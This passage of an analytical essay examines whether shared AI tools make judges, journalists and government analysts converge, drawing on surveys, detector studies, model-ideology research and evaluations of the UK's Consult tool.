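If these answers are accurate, suggested sentences of the kind that shifted people's views in the autocomplete experiments have little influence on federal judges so far. Research matters more, because it determines which precedents a judge reads, and for research many judges use the same company's products:

| Tool | Judges who had used it for work | Weekly or daily |
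|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research (Thomson Reuters) | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Lexis AI tools | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 0% |

Judges and lawyers both searched Westlaw long before it had AI features. But a traditional search returns a long list from which each reader picks, while an AI tool writes an answer that relies on a few cases. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. Judges and lawyers may therefore rely on the same cases more often. Wu also cites a 2024 Stanford study in which the two companies' tools made mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly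 since.

The survey can't establish how many federal judges use AI. LawNext gives its margin of error as about 9 percentage points, but that allows only for chance, not for the 390 judges who didn't reply. If none of those judges used AI, the share of users among the 502 would be 14 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while some who use it may have preferred not to say so. The answers also depended on the question. Fifteen judges reported using at least one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly, but then said that they don't use AI in their work.

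Law clerks probably use AI more than the survey shows. About 40 per cent of judges said others in their chambers used it for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to overlook such use than to imagine it, and some judges admitted they didn't know whether others used it. One judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who did and passed on the findings.

AI use can introduce mistakes into rulings. In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, issued documents containing errors such as citations to nonexistent cases and false quotations. They attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers alerted the judges to these errors, but they would have noticed a precedent the judges had left out only if their own research had found it.

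### A judge who decides first

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, describes his own use of AI in *Judging AI* (2025). One trial, over a Texas election law, had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His staff loaded the record into Merlin, a document search tool that uses a language model to summarize what it finds. Rodriguez used a summary to locate evidence, and he could check the summary by following its links to the testimony.

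After publishing his ruling on two of the challenges, he tested whether Merlin could have drafted part of it. Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries of the documents and then a 12-page draft based on the summaries. Only two or three pages of the draft were relevant.

Both the draft and Rodriguez applied strict scrutiny, a demanding test for laws that restrict speech. But he suspected that Merlin had chosen it because the plaintiffs, who argued for that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If he was right, he and Merlin arrived at the same test in different ways, and Merlin could choose the wrong test whenever the side with the weaker argument writes more. His suspicion concerns a single answer, but removing some of the plaintiffs' briefs and asking again would be an easy way to test it.

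At that time, Rodriguez didn't use AI to draft any order he filed. He told Wu that by 2026 he sometimes did, in areas of law he knew well and only after deciding the case. Before a hearing, he usually gives the parties' filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of their claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Two state judges told Wu that they also decide before they have AI draft anything.

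Deciding first prevents the draft from anchoring the judge, a risk that Rodriguez describes. But the timeline can still influence him, because he reads it before he decides. In the benefits case, a timeline that omits the hospital letter could lead a judge to uphold the refusal, and the AI draft would then give well-written reasons for that decision.

### Arguments written with a model

Judges may also read a model's arguments before consulting one themselves, because the parties use AI too. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study by Shah and Levy, who ran Pangram's AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, but 1.0 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18.0 per cent from early 2026. These percentages would fit a sample of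 200 complaints a year, which would give the latest figure a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The older complaints show that the detector rarely mistakes ordinary legal English for AI text. Such a baseline is essential because a detector's results can depend heavily on its settings. La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA* reports that, in a Stanford study of state courts, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints as its settings changed. Researchers can estimate how many complaints contain AI text by comparing them with complaints from before ChatGPT, but they cannot tell which ones do. The study found signs of AI in 38 per cent of complaints filed in Santa Clara County in 2026, excluding debt collection. The share was 72 per cent for complaints from people without a lawyer and 34 per cent for those signed by lawyers.

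Evidence on judges' own opinions is much weaker. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis of federal court opinions by Denain. LearnFormula's *The Bench to Bar AI Convergence* refers to a study that examined more than 2,000 federal appeals court opinions and found AI use. Neither an informal analysis nor a second-hand report is a sound basis for an estimate. A reliable count would have to exclude quotations, since a judge who quotes an AI-written brief puts AI text into her opinion without using a model. Even that count would miss most of the use that judges reported in the survey, because research leaves no model text to detect.

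The federal court in Vermont shows how the parties' arguments could converge. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year there, but in fiscal year 2024 they filed more than 1,100. Nearly all the growth came from petitions asking the court to order the immigration service to decide delayed applications. Online guides recommend drafting the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and filing it in Vermont, because the court has a reputation for speed.

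Suppose that most of these petitions leave out the same useful argument. Opposing lawyers are good at catching errors that hurt their own client, but the government's lawyers have no reason to supply this argument, because it would help the other side. Only the judge or her clerks are likely to notice the gap, and they may miss it too if they research the question with a similar model.

Most of these petitioners would probably not have found the argument on their own either, and a model may suggest other arguments they would never have thought of. There is also no sign that AI-written complaints have generally swayed judges. Shah and Levy found that the overall distribution of case outcomes had barely changed, although outcomes in particular types of case could have changed more.

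Text that looks AI-written may count against the party who files it. In the case of a man accused of registering to vote as a non-citizen, Judge Mark Pittman criticized defence filings for subtly distorting the law with arguments clearly generated by AI. According to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia usó un detector de IA* (2026), prosecutors ran several filings through the AI detector Pangram, with mixed results, and argued that they shouldn't have to answer partly AI-written filings on the merits. The defence lawyers said that they had reviewed the text and that prosecutors had identified no false citations.

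Pittman's criticism suggests that an attentive judge can notice a doubtful argument even in fluent prose. But if courts accepted the prosecutors' position, they would lose some of the benefit of hearing two sides, because opponents expose bad arguments by answering them.

The volume of filings may matter more than their style. By the second quarter of 2025, parties without lawyers were adding 158 per cent more entries to court records in the first 180 days of their cases than before AI. This gives judges a reason to rely on summaries, and heavy workloads make people less likely to check automated output. Shah and Levy suggest, among other remedies, letting judges use AI more in drafting.

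### Which way models might pull

If judges use models more, the effect on their decisions will depend partly on how models answer legal questions. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran compared models with human judges. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago, Posner described an experiment in which judges considered a war crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The defendant's character slightly influenced the human judges but not the models, which followed the law. Another experiment tested which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The human judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

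A shared assistant might therefore pull judges towards applying rules strictly. That would be a clear gain for technical questions with a right answer, but the benefit is less clear elsewhere. Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In the benefits case, sympathy could lead a judge to ignore a valid rule, but it could also lead the judge to wonder why the woman missed her assessment and look for the hospital letter. An experiment that gives every judge the same short set of facts can't measure whether sympathy prompts a judge to look for more evidence. It also compares models with judges, so it doesn't show how far a judge with an assistant would move towards the model's answer.

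Models may also have a political lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 40 models vote on 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The prompt, whose wording varied slightly, told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". They then compared these answers with the votes of 16 justices. This comparison covers at most 1,444 cases, because the other 305 had no recorded votes by individual justices.

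To place models and justices on one political scale, they used a statistical model that estimates the positions most likely to produce the observed votes. In its usual form, the probability that voter *i* chooses a given side in case *j* is

*P*ᵢⱼ = Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)

where θᵢ is the voter's position from left to right, βⱼ is how sharply the case divides left from right, and αⱼ sets how far along the scale the dividing point falls. The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In a case that everyone decides the same way, βⱼ is close to zero and the votes reveal little about anyone's politics.

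All the models on the resulting scale were to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, both moderate conservatives. Several were near the centre, while a few small models were further left than Justice Jackson. The models also clustered more tightly than the justices. But the scale includes only 32 of the 40 models, because the others answered "Neither" in more than half the cases. It also places Justice Gorsuch closer to the centre than Roberts, the reverse of how most observers rank them, so small differences in position may not mean much.

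The tight clustering supports the claim that different models lean in similar directions, though the justices are an unusually varied comparison group because presidents of two parties chose them partly for their opposing views. Another part of the study gives a better reason to expect a common lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared versions of three families of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On questions from a voter survey, this training moved all three towards the position of strong Democrats and made their answers more consistently partisan.

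How a model votes when prompted is still weak evidence of what happens when a judge drafts with it. The model in the study had to pick a side from a short description of each case, without briefs or evidence. A judge who decides first, as Rodriguez does, tells the model which side won, so the model's own choice may never affect the draft. In the British writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, models mostly made people's stated opinions sound stronger, which suggests that a conservative judge would get a more forceful conservative opinion.

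A model's political lean also depends on the role the prompt gives it. GLM 5 Turbo was among the models nearest the centre when prompted to vote as a justice, but among the most liberal when prompted to answer as a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues found that rewording the voter prompt made little difference, but this doesn't show that a model would have the same lean when summarizing a brief or writing an order.

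The lean is more likely to matter when a judge asks an open question before deciding, such as which factors should count in a close case. Even then, it may not persuade her. In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss policy with a model and found that their views did not measurably shift unless the model was instructed to argue for one side. However, the voters knew which issue was in dispute, unlike a judge whose research tool omits a line of precedent.

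### The case for consistency

Some scholars would welcome more agreement among judges. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat unexplained variation between judges as error. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, and one gets two years and the other six because they appeared before different judges, the system has treated at least one of them unfairly. These errors don't cancel out over many cases, because a sentence that is too long doesn't make up for somebody else's that is too short.

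They divide error into bias, the average mistake, and noise, the variation around that average:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence is four years and three judges would give two, four and six. The bias is zero, but the average squared error is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. With a shared assistant, all three give five years. The noise is then zero and the bias is one year, so the average squared error is 1. By this measure the assistant has improved sentencing, even though every sentence is now a year too long. The same would be true of any shared bias below about 1.6 years.

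This is a strong argument for consistency wherever judges differ for reasons nobody could defend, such as mood or general severity. But the formula doesn't account for how courts discover their mistakes. When similar defendants get two and six years, their lawyers can point to the difference and ask for an explanation. The sentences show no sign of a mistake if everyone gets five, and an appeal judge who uses the same assistant may also think five years is normal.

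Disagreement about the law is even more useful. A dissenting judge publishes the best case against the majority's rule, and later courts or legislators can adopt that argument. Federal appeals courts in different regions can read the same statute differently. Lawyers then see how each reading works in practice, and the conflict makes the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question. If every court researched the statute with the same tool and adopted the first plausible reading it offered, the conflict might never arise.

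This reply supports disagreement that judges explain in public. It doesn't justify noise in sentencing, since a prisoner gains nothing from being part of an unplanned experiment. The two sides are compatible if courts can reduce arbitrary differences in outcomes without discouraging reasoned disagreement. Zhang and Xu propose something similar in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), treating consistency as a merit in technical tasks and a potential fault in tasks that require value judgments. Their evidence is mostly about what lawyers, judges and the public find acceptable rather than what makes decisions correct.

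The way judges currently use AI could make their written reasons more alike without making their sentencing more consistent. If a judge decides on a sentence first and then has a model write the reasons, the sentence still reflects her own severity, but the reasons may become more like other judges'. A harsh judge and a lenient one could cite the same precedents in the same order, which would make the difference between them harder to see and to challenge.

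### Writing as a test of a decision

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". A judge trying to explain a tentative decision may find that a precedent doesn't support the next step, or that an awkward fact doesn't fit the argument, and change her mind. On this view, writing is part of deciding, and a judge who leaves the drafting to an AI assistant loses a chance to discover that she is wrong. *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write* (Mukherjee and Chakrabarty, 2026) raises the same concern about lawyers, whose training is meant to teach them to think in a particular way.

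The election-law draft shows how a model can hide such a gap. To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning roughly that the law harms it in a way the court can remedy. Merlin's draft listed general kinds of harm and stated that many of the organizations had shown standing, but it didn't establish which of them had standing to challenge the particular restriction at issue. A judge writing that paragraph herself would have had to name an organization and describe its harm, and would have got stuck if the record contained neither. The model produced a smooth paragraph anyway. Rodriguez noticed the problem, but he had already written his own ruling on the same claims.

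Other evidence suggests that people are less demanding when they read a finished draft than when they write their own. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, for example, people seldom edited the AI's version of their opinion. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives for its answer may not be what produced it. If so, a model's ability to justify a decision is weak evidence that the decision follows from the law.

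There is good reason to doubt that the test catches much, though. When a court splits five to four, each side writes a coherent opinion, so a skilled writer can often make a coherent case for either result. Writing may also entrench a decision, since the autocomplete experiments suggest that people adjust their views to match what they have written. And the test works only on facts the writer knows. The refusal of the woman's disability benefit is easier to write without the hospital letter, because nothing then contradicts the claim that she gave no explanation.

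Many judges also gave up part of the test long before AI, by having clerks write first drafts. A clerk who can't make the argument work can tell the judge, so the test still works as long as the clerk does the writing. If the clerk has a model write the draft, both the clerk and the judge may miss the problem. This makes it concerning that some judges in the survey didn't know whether their clerks used AI.

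Rodriguez suggests using AI to question a draft's accuracy after it is complete. A judge who writes her own opinion and then asks a model for the strongest objections still benefits from writing it, and may learn of a point she missed. She will probably learn more from a model that neither she nor the parties have already used, since it is less likely to repeat their omissions.

Researchers could test whether writing an opinion helps judges catch mistakes in their decisions. Judges would first record a tentative decision in a set of realistic cases, in some of which the obvious answer has a hidden flaw. Half the judges would then write the opinions themselves, and half would edit a model's drafts. If writing helps, the judges who wrote their own opinions should change their minds more often than those who edited drafts in the cases with a hidden flaw, but not in the other cases.

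## Newsrooms

Newspapers publish thousands of dated, signed articles a day, so researchers can look for AI text in the news on a scale nobody has managed for judges' opinions. They have found it harder to learn whether reporters who use models choose the same angles and overlook the same facts. That question matters more if the press is to act as a check on courts and officials.

### How much news text comes from models

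*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count of AI text in newspapers. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector, which other researchers used on the conference reviews and the Pakistani judgments, classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI text.

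Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so independent checks are important. A rival detector, GPTZero, labelled 1,000 news articles and matched 98.4 per cent of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4 per cent of its "AI" labels. If those rates hold for the whole sample, GPTZero would flag about 8.6 per cent of it. The choice of detector therefore barely affects the total, though it might change the label on a single article. Pangram also flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. However, Pangram could make more mistakes on formulaic local news than on opinion pieces in national papers.

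The average hides large differences:

| Articles | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

Weather articles contained AI text more often than articles on any other topic. At one owner, Advance Publications, 81 per cent of them did. Using a model to turn a forecast into a paragraph poses little danger to anyone's independence. Stories that scrutinise a court or an agency are more likely to be about crime and law, where the rate of AI text was a little over half the average.

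In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 contained AI text, compared with 0.71 per cent of other articles. The papers' own veteran columnists hardly used it (under 0.5 per cent). Guest writers used it more, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. So much of the AI text in these papers comes from people whom reporters are supposed to scrutinize. AI text can also enter through quotations. Russell and colleagues describe an article that a reporter apparently wrote unaided but that quoted a statement the detector classed as AI-generated.

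Newspapers seldom tell readers when an article uses AI. Russell and colleagues checked one article flagged for AI use from each of 200 newspapers and found that only seven of the articles disclosed it. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

AI-generated articles also contained more mistakes. The researchers checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Small papers with few editors use AI more, which may explain part of the gap. Typical errors were made-up quotations and wrong statistics or dates. Two papers are unlikely to invent the same quotation independently, and another reporter can expose it by calling the person quoted, but an omission that several papers share is much harder to discover.

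Over half of journalists use AI to edit their work and about a third use it to generate text, according to a 2025 survey by Radcliffe that Russell and colleagues cite. As in the courts, research done with a model leaves no text for a detector to find.

### Words that spread through the news

Another group of studies looks for words that models favour. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first had to find out which words those are. He took up to 100,000 sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, cut each in half and had GPT-4.1-mini write a new second half. He then compared the first twelve words or so of the model's ending with the human one, and gave each word a score:

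score = ln(share of model endings with the word / share of human endings with the word)

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, a ratio of more than 300 to 1 and a score of 5.75. The model favoured verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

Juzek then tracked the 20 highest-scoring words in each language through real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose 15.1 per cent, while words that the model and people had used equally often became 4.5 per cent less common. The frequency of the high-scoring words rose 25.5 per cent in English and 70.8 per cent in German, but fell by about 30 per cent or more in Japanese and Persian. The mix of websites in the collection changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for that. He treats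 the results as correlational.

The English rise also starts from a very low level. If "emphasize" rose by the average for its group, it would go from 16 to about 20 in every 100,000 endings, still far below the model's 5,180. Models also differ in which words they favour. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but at only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. Newsrooms that use different companies' models may therefore pick up somewhat different habits.

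Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found the same rise in words associated with language models but no loss of variety. They compared about 33,000 articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, from online papers and magazines in 20 countries. Words that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release rose from 0.230 per cent of the vocabulary in 2018 to 0.347 per cent in 2024, not counting common words such as "the". That increase was about seven times the difference between random halves of a single year's articles. Two of their three measures of vocabulary variety barely changed, and the third rose.

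This null result is weak evidence for or against convergence between newsrooms, because all three measures count how often an article repeats its own words. If every newspaper printed the same article with a varied vocabulary, each copy would score well. Fitterer and colleagues also doubt that the measures suit the question.

The earlier finding on Patch, the community news source, is also weaker than it looks as evidence that AI had no effect. Sourati and colleagues tested whether the share of AI text predicted the fall in stylistic variety, but their test used values from up to 20 months back in a series of only 71 months, which left very little data to tell a real relationship from noise. Newspapers that use little AI do seem to have changed little. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that the grammar and vocabulary of human-written *New York Times* articles stayed much the same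 over the study period. It also found that newer models trained to follow instructions wrote less varied text than older models without that training.

Even a large and well-measured change in vocabulary would be weak evidence that newspapers frame events alike. Two newspapers can both write that a minister "emphasized" her record, one to praise it and the other to show that it is false. Framing often depends on ordinary words that would not be on a list of AI vocabulary. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a German radio journalist explains that "people opened their shops again" is neutral, while "people could open their shops again" hints that somebody had been stopping them. A model that added or removed "could" in a thousand articles would change how they frame events, but neither vocabulary study would detect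 the change.

### Do models choose the same angle?

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for framing through selective emphasis or omission in news summaries by 27 models. Other models labelled 15,499 examples, and experts labelled 320 to check and calibrate those labels. The models' summaries often contained framing at higher rates than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. A reporter who reads only a summary may therefore absorb its emphasis along with the facts. But the study did not measure whether different models chose the same frame, and models that each slanted stories differently could produce the same rates.

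*Data Journalist Agent* (2026) has the closest comparison of angles. It tests Data2Story, an AI system that turns data into illustrated articles, on 18 subjects that human authors had already covered for outlets such as *The Economist* and *The Pudding*, a site for visual essays. The researchers broke the human and AI articles into claims and checked how much of each article's angle appeared in the other. The AI version included 50.4 per cent of the human angle, but the human version included only 35.1 per cent of the AI angle.

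The first figure probably overstates how often the system would find a reporter's angle on its own, because it often had the reporter's article among its sources and cited it in 14 of the 18 cases. For *The Pudding*, where the human article served as the dataset, 44.3 per cent of the system's claims cited that article. Even with this help, the system mainly picked up easy, predictable angles and had more trouble reproducing an author's line of argument.

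If newspapers handed such work to a system like this, they might all keep the obvious parts of a story and lose the parts that made one paper's version different. The comparison can't confirm this because it has only one AI article and one human article on each subject. A direct test would give the same documents to ten reporters working alone and ten working with models, then calculate the effective number of angles in each group, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for metaphors.

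The University of Florida's *Study* summarizes a 2024 paper that compared CNN and Fox News transcripts on abortion and immigration with text from GPT-2, a model that is now far out of date. The human coverage ranged over more topics, while the model's text stayed closer to the subject. Despite its narrower focus, the model's text was more positive and less biased overall than the human news.

### What never reaches the reporter

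Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and several said they use a chatbot well before they start writing. One Chinese journalist used to search the web query by query but now has ChatGPT or Claude organize the background and suggest angles that others may have missed. When she asked about a topic she had covered before, the chatbot's answer consisted entirely of her own articles. The chatbot also failed to find Arabic sources on a Middle Eastern foundation and couldn't read the WeChat accounts where many Chinese companies publish their announcements.

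Yu and colleagues then tested how a source can go missing from AI answers. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, had published an article about how much groundwater a factory could extract. The researchers asked GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 when the factory's permit expired and how much water it allowed. GPT-6 and Claude couldn't find the figures. Gemini gave wrong ones, putting the annual limit at 450,000 cubic metres when it was 1.3 million. When given the article's web address, all three answered correctly.

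In another test, the three systems found a Chinese study of deaths during a heatwave and reported its main findings. All of them left out a higher estimate from a supplementary table, which put the excess deaths at 1,308 instead of 1,036.

These cases resemble the missing hospital letter in the benefits example, because models from three companies left out the same fact. Yu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate how omissions arise, so the cases don't show how common omissions are. They also made no comparison with reporters using an ordinary search engine. Those reporters might have missed the supplementary table too, although they could at least have seen which search results they hadn't opened.

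Nine of the 16 professionals described problems of this general kind, such as incomplete searches or summaries without important context. Most treated these as faults to fix with a better prompt or a check of the original, and seldom as a limit on the range of views in the news. Their employers may not know which models staff use, and so can't tell whether they all depend on the same one. One German editor, for example, used her own AI assistant at work because the official one didn't meet all her needs.

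### Wire copy and imitation

Newspapers shared sources long before chatbots. News agencies sell the same reports, known as wire copy, to many papers, and press offices send out text that busy reporters can print with few changes. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University found that about 60 per cent of the British newspaper stories they studied came wholly or mainly from wire copy or public relations material.

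Journalists also copy one another. For *News at Work* (2010), Pablo Boczkowski studied newsrooms in Buenos Aires, where journalists watched their competitors' websites throughout the day. The web gave them far more information, yet their papers' choice of stories became more alike.

By comparison, AI text in 9 per cent of articles is a modest addition. The two percentages come from different countries and measure different things, but the alternative to AI is often a lightly edited press release rather than an independent investigation. An assistant could even help in such cases, if a reporter used it to find weak points in the release.

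But wire copy has safeguards that a model's answer lacks. It arrives with the agency's name on it, so an editor knows where it came from and can guess that other papers have it too. If the agency discovers a mistake, it can send a correction to every subscriber. Researchers can also match a printed story with the original, as the Cardiff team did, even though the papers they studied rarely credited the agency. When ten reporters ask a model about the same benefit cuts, each gets a differently worded answer. If all ten answers leave out the same group of claimants, nobody has a list of recipients to send a correction to.

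A model can also hide borrowing that used to be visible. In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of chatbot conversations for those of journalists at two news agencies and matched their requests with published articles. Some journalists had pasted in other agencies' articles, or confidential messages from sources, asked the model to write a story, and published the result with little editing. The median overlap between the model's draft and the published story was 0.62, on a score based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, where 1 means that they are identical. The published wording may still differ enough from the other agency's article that a search for copied phrases would miss the connection.

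Assistants also affect a later stage of reporting than wire copy does, the choice of questions. Two reporters who start from the same agency report can each think of different questions to ask the minister. One participant told Yu and colleagues that a manager had suggested getting a dozen questions from AI if the participant couldn't think of any. If both reporters do that, they may ask the same questions as well as start from the same facts. The minister's press office, which may have drafted its release with a similar model, could prepare by asking the model for questions too.

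### How AI could widen coverage

The most direct argument that AI widens coverage comes from a German public-service editor, who told Yu and colleagues that journalists keep calling the experts they know and thought AI could suggest others. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar benefit among people who were already copying one another. Data2Story offers some support, because nearly two-thirds of its angle on each subject was absent from the human article. A reporter could use such a system to find more stories in a dataset or a long official report, although the comparison doesn't show how many of the additional points were worth printing.

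AI also lets newsrooms cover things they would otherwise ignore. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that automation allowed Reuters to increase its coverage of company earnings by 400 per cent and to publish within six to eight seconds. Investors benefit from reports on more companies, but these reports mostly repeat what the companies have announced, so they add little independent scrutiny.

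Translation is more likely to widen coverage, because it can serve people who had little news in their own language. It may partly explain the high rate of AI text in American articles in languages other than English, most of which are in Spanish. To test whether the detector mistakes machine translation for AI writing, Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 articles into 12 languages. Translation usually lowered the AI score. The researchers did not test human translation or other translation software, so they can't say how much of the Spanish text began as English articles. If much of it did, Spanish-speaking readers gain access to the news but don't get a second newsroom's judgment about it.

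Yu and colleagues tested a related use, rewriting one story for different audiences. Four models adapted 12 articles from Germany, Australia and China for five groups, including young people, older radio listeners and specialists. A researcher and a journalist had picked two to four essential facts in each article, and the table shows how many of these the rewritten versions kept.

| Model | Plain request to adapt | Request that also forbids changes of meaning |
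|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% |

None of the 480 versions left out enough to change the main idea, but about a quarter of the essential facts were missing, even though each article had only a few. An editor who checks only for accuracy would miss these omissions, since a version can leave out a safeguard and still contain no false statement. DeepSeek's version of a German story on turning empty buildings into cheap housing told young readers about the plan, but not that safety rules would still apply. Its version for people with limited German kept that fact.

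Yu and colleagues did not compare the models with human editors, who also drop facts when they cut an article to 120–180 words. Between a model's versions for two audiences, an average of 21 per cent (DeepSeek) to 29 per cent (Qwen) of the essential facts that appeared in either version were missing from one of them. So a model doesn't necessarily omit the same facts every time, and readers of several versions could together learn more than readers of one. The study compared audiences only within each model. To learn whether rival newspapers would lose the same fact, the researchers would need to compare the four models' versions for the same audience.

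Models may also preserve differences between reporters by agreeing with the view each one starts from. One journalist in the interviews found that a chatbot gave opposite answers when she framed a question differently, and supported both with sources from the same outlet. Another said that it tended to agree with the approach they had started from. If one reporter suspects that the benefits agency is hiding something and another assumes that claimants miss their assessments through carelessness, a model that agrees with both could push their views further apart. The two would then work better as separate checks than if they had received the same answer, but the second reporter would be even less likely to look for the hospital letter.

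## Government offices

An official may use a model to summarize comments from the public or outside experts, draft a memo or regulation, or write the statement explaining a decision. Summaries matter most for whether later checks are independent, because the ministers, judges and reporters who work from a summary lack whatever it left out. A draft can supply reasons the official would not have thought of. She has usually made the decision before she writes the public explanation, so the model mainly affects how the decision looks to outsiders.

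### How Consult forms themes

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of common themes, and then label every response with the themes it mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, does most of this with a language model. DSIT's *Consult*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes the steps:

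1. The model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o, adds background to the consultation question.
2. It labels each response as for or against the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges similar topics into a much shorter list.
5. It rewords the topics so that they no longer express agreement or disagreement.
6. It matches each response to the topics on the final list.

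Officials review the list before the last step, and can merge, split, add or rename themes.

Merging and rewording complaints can change how an issue is framed. Suppose some people write that benefits staff never ask why claimants miss assessments, while others want more flexible appointments. Both complaints could end up under the heading "assessment process", which leaves out the criticism of staff.

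Few departments depend on Consult so far. As of September 2026, DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reported that the team was testing it on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out in 2027.

### Agreement with human analysts

The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

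F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If the tool picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The benefits figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The water figures come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The press release's main comparison is more favourable to Consult, which agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83 per cent of the time, while the groups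 agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. But Consult had two chances to match, since agreement with either group counted, while each group could match only the other.

The benefits result doesn't show that Consult labels responses as well as a person would, because reviewers saw the themes Consult had already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. In the phase with one reviewer per response, reviewers left the ticks unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. If two people each do that independently, both will leave the ticks alone in only 53 per cent of cases (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same changes, each will agree with the tool more than with the other, however good the tool is. The actual agreement between reviewers, 65 per cent, fits this pattern.

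The two figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between them. For responses from an online campaign, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Agreement between reviewers might have risen just as much, but it could not be measured with only one.

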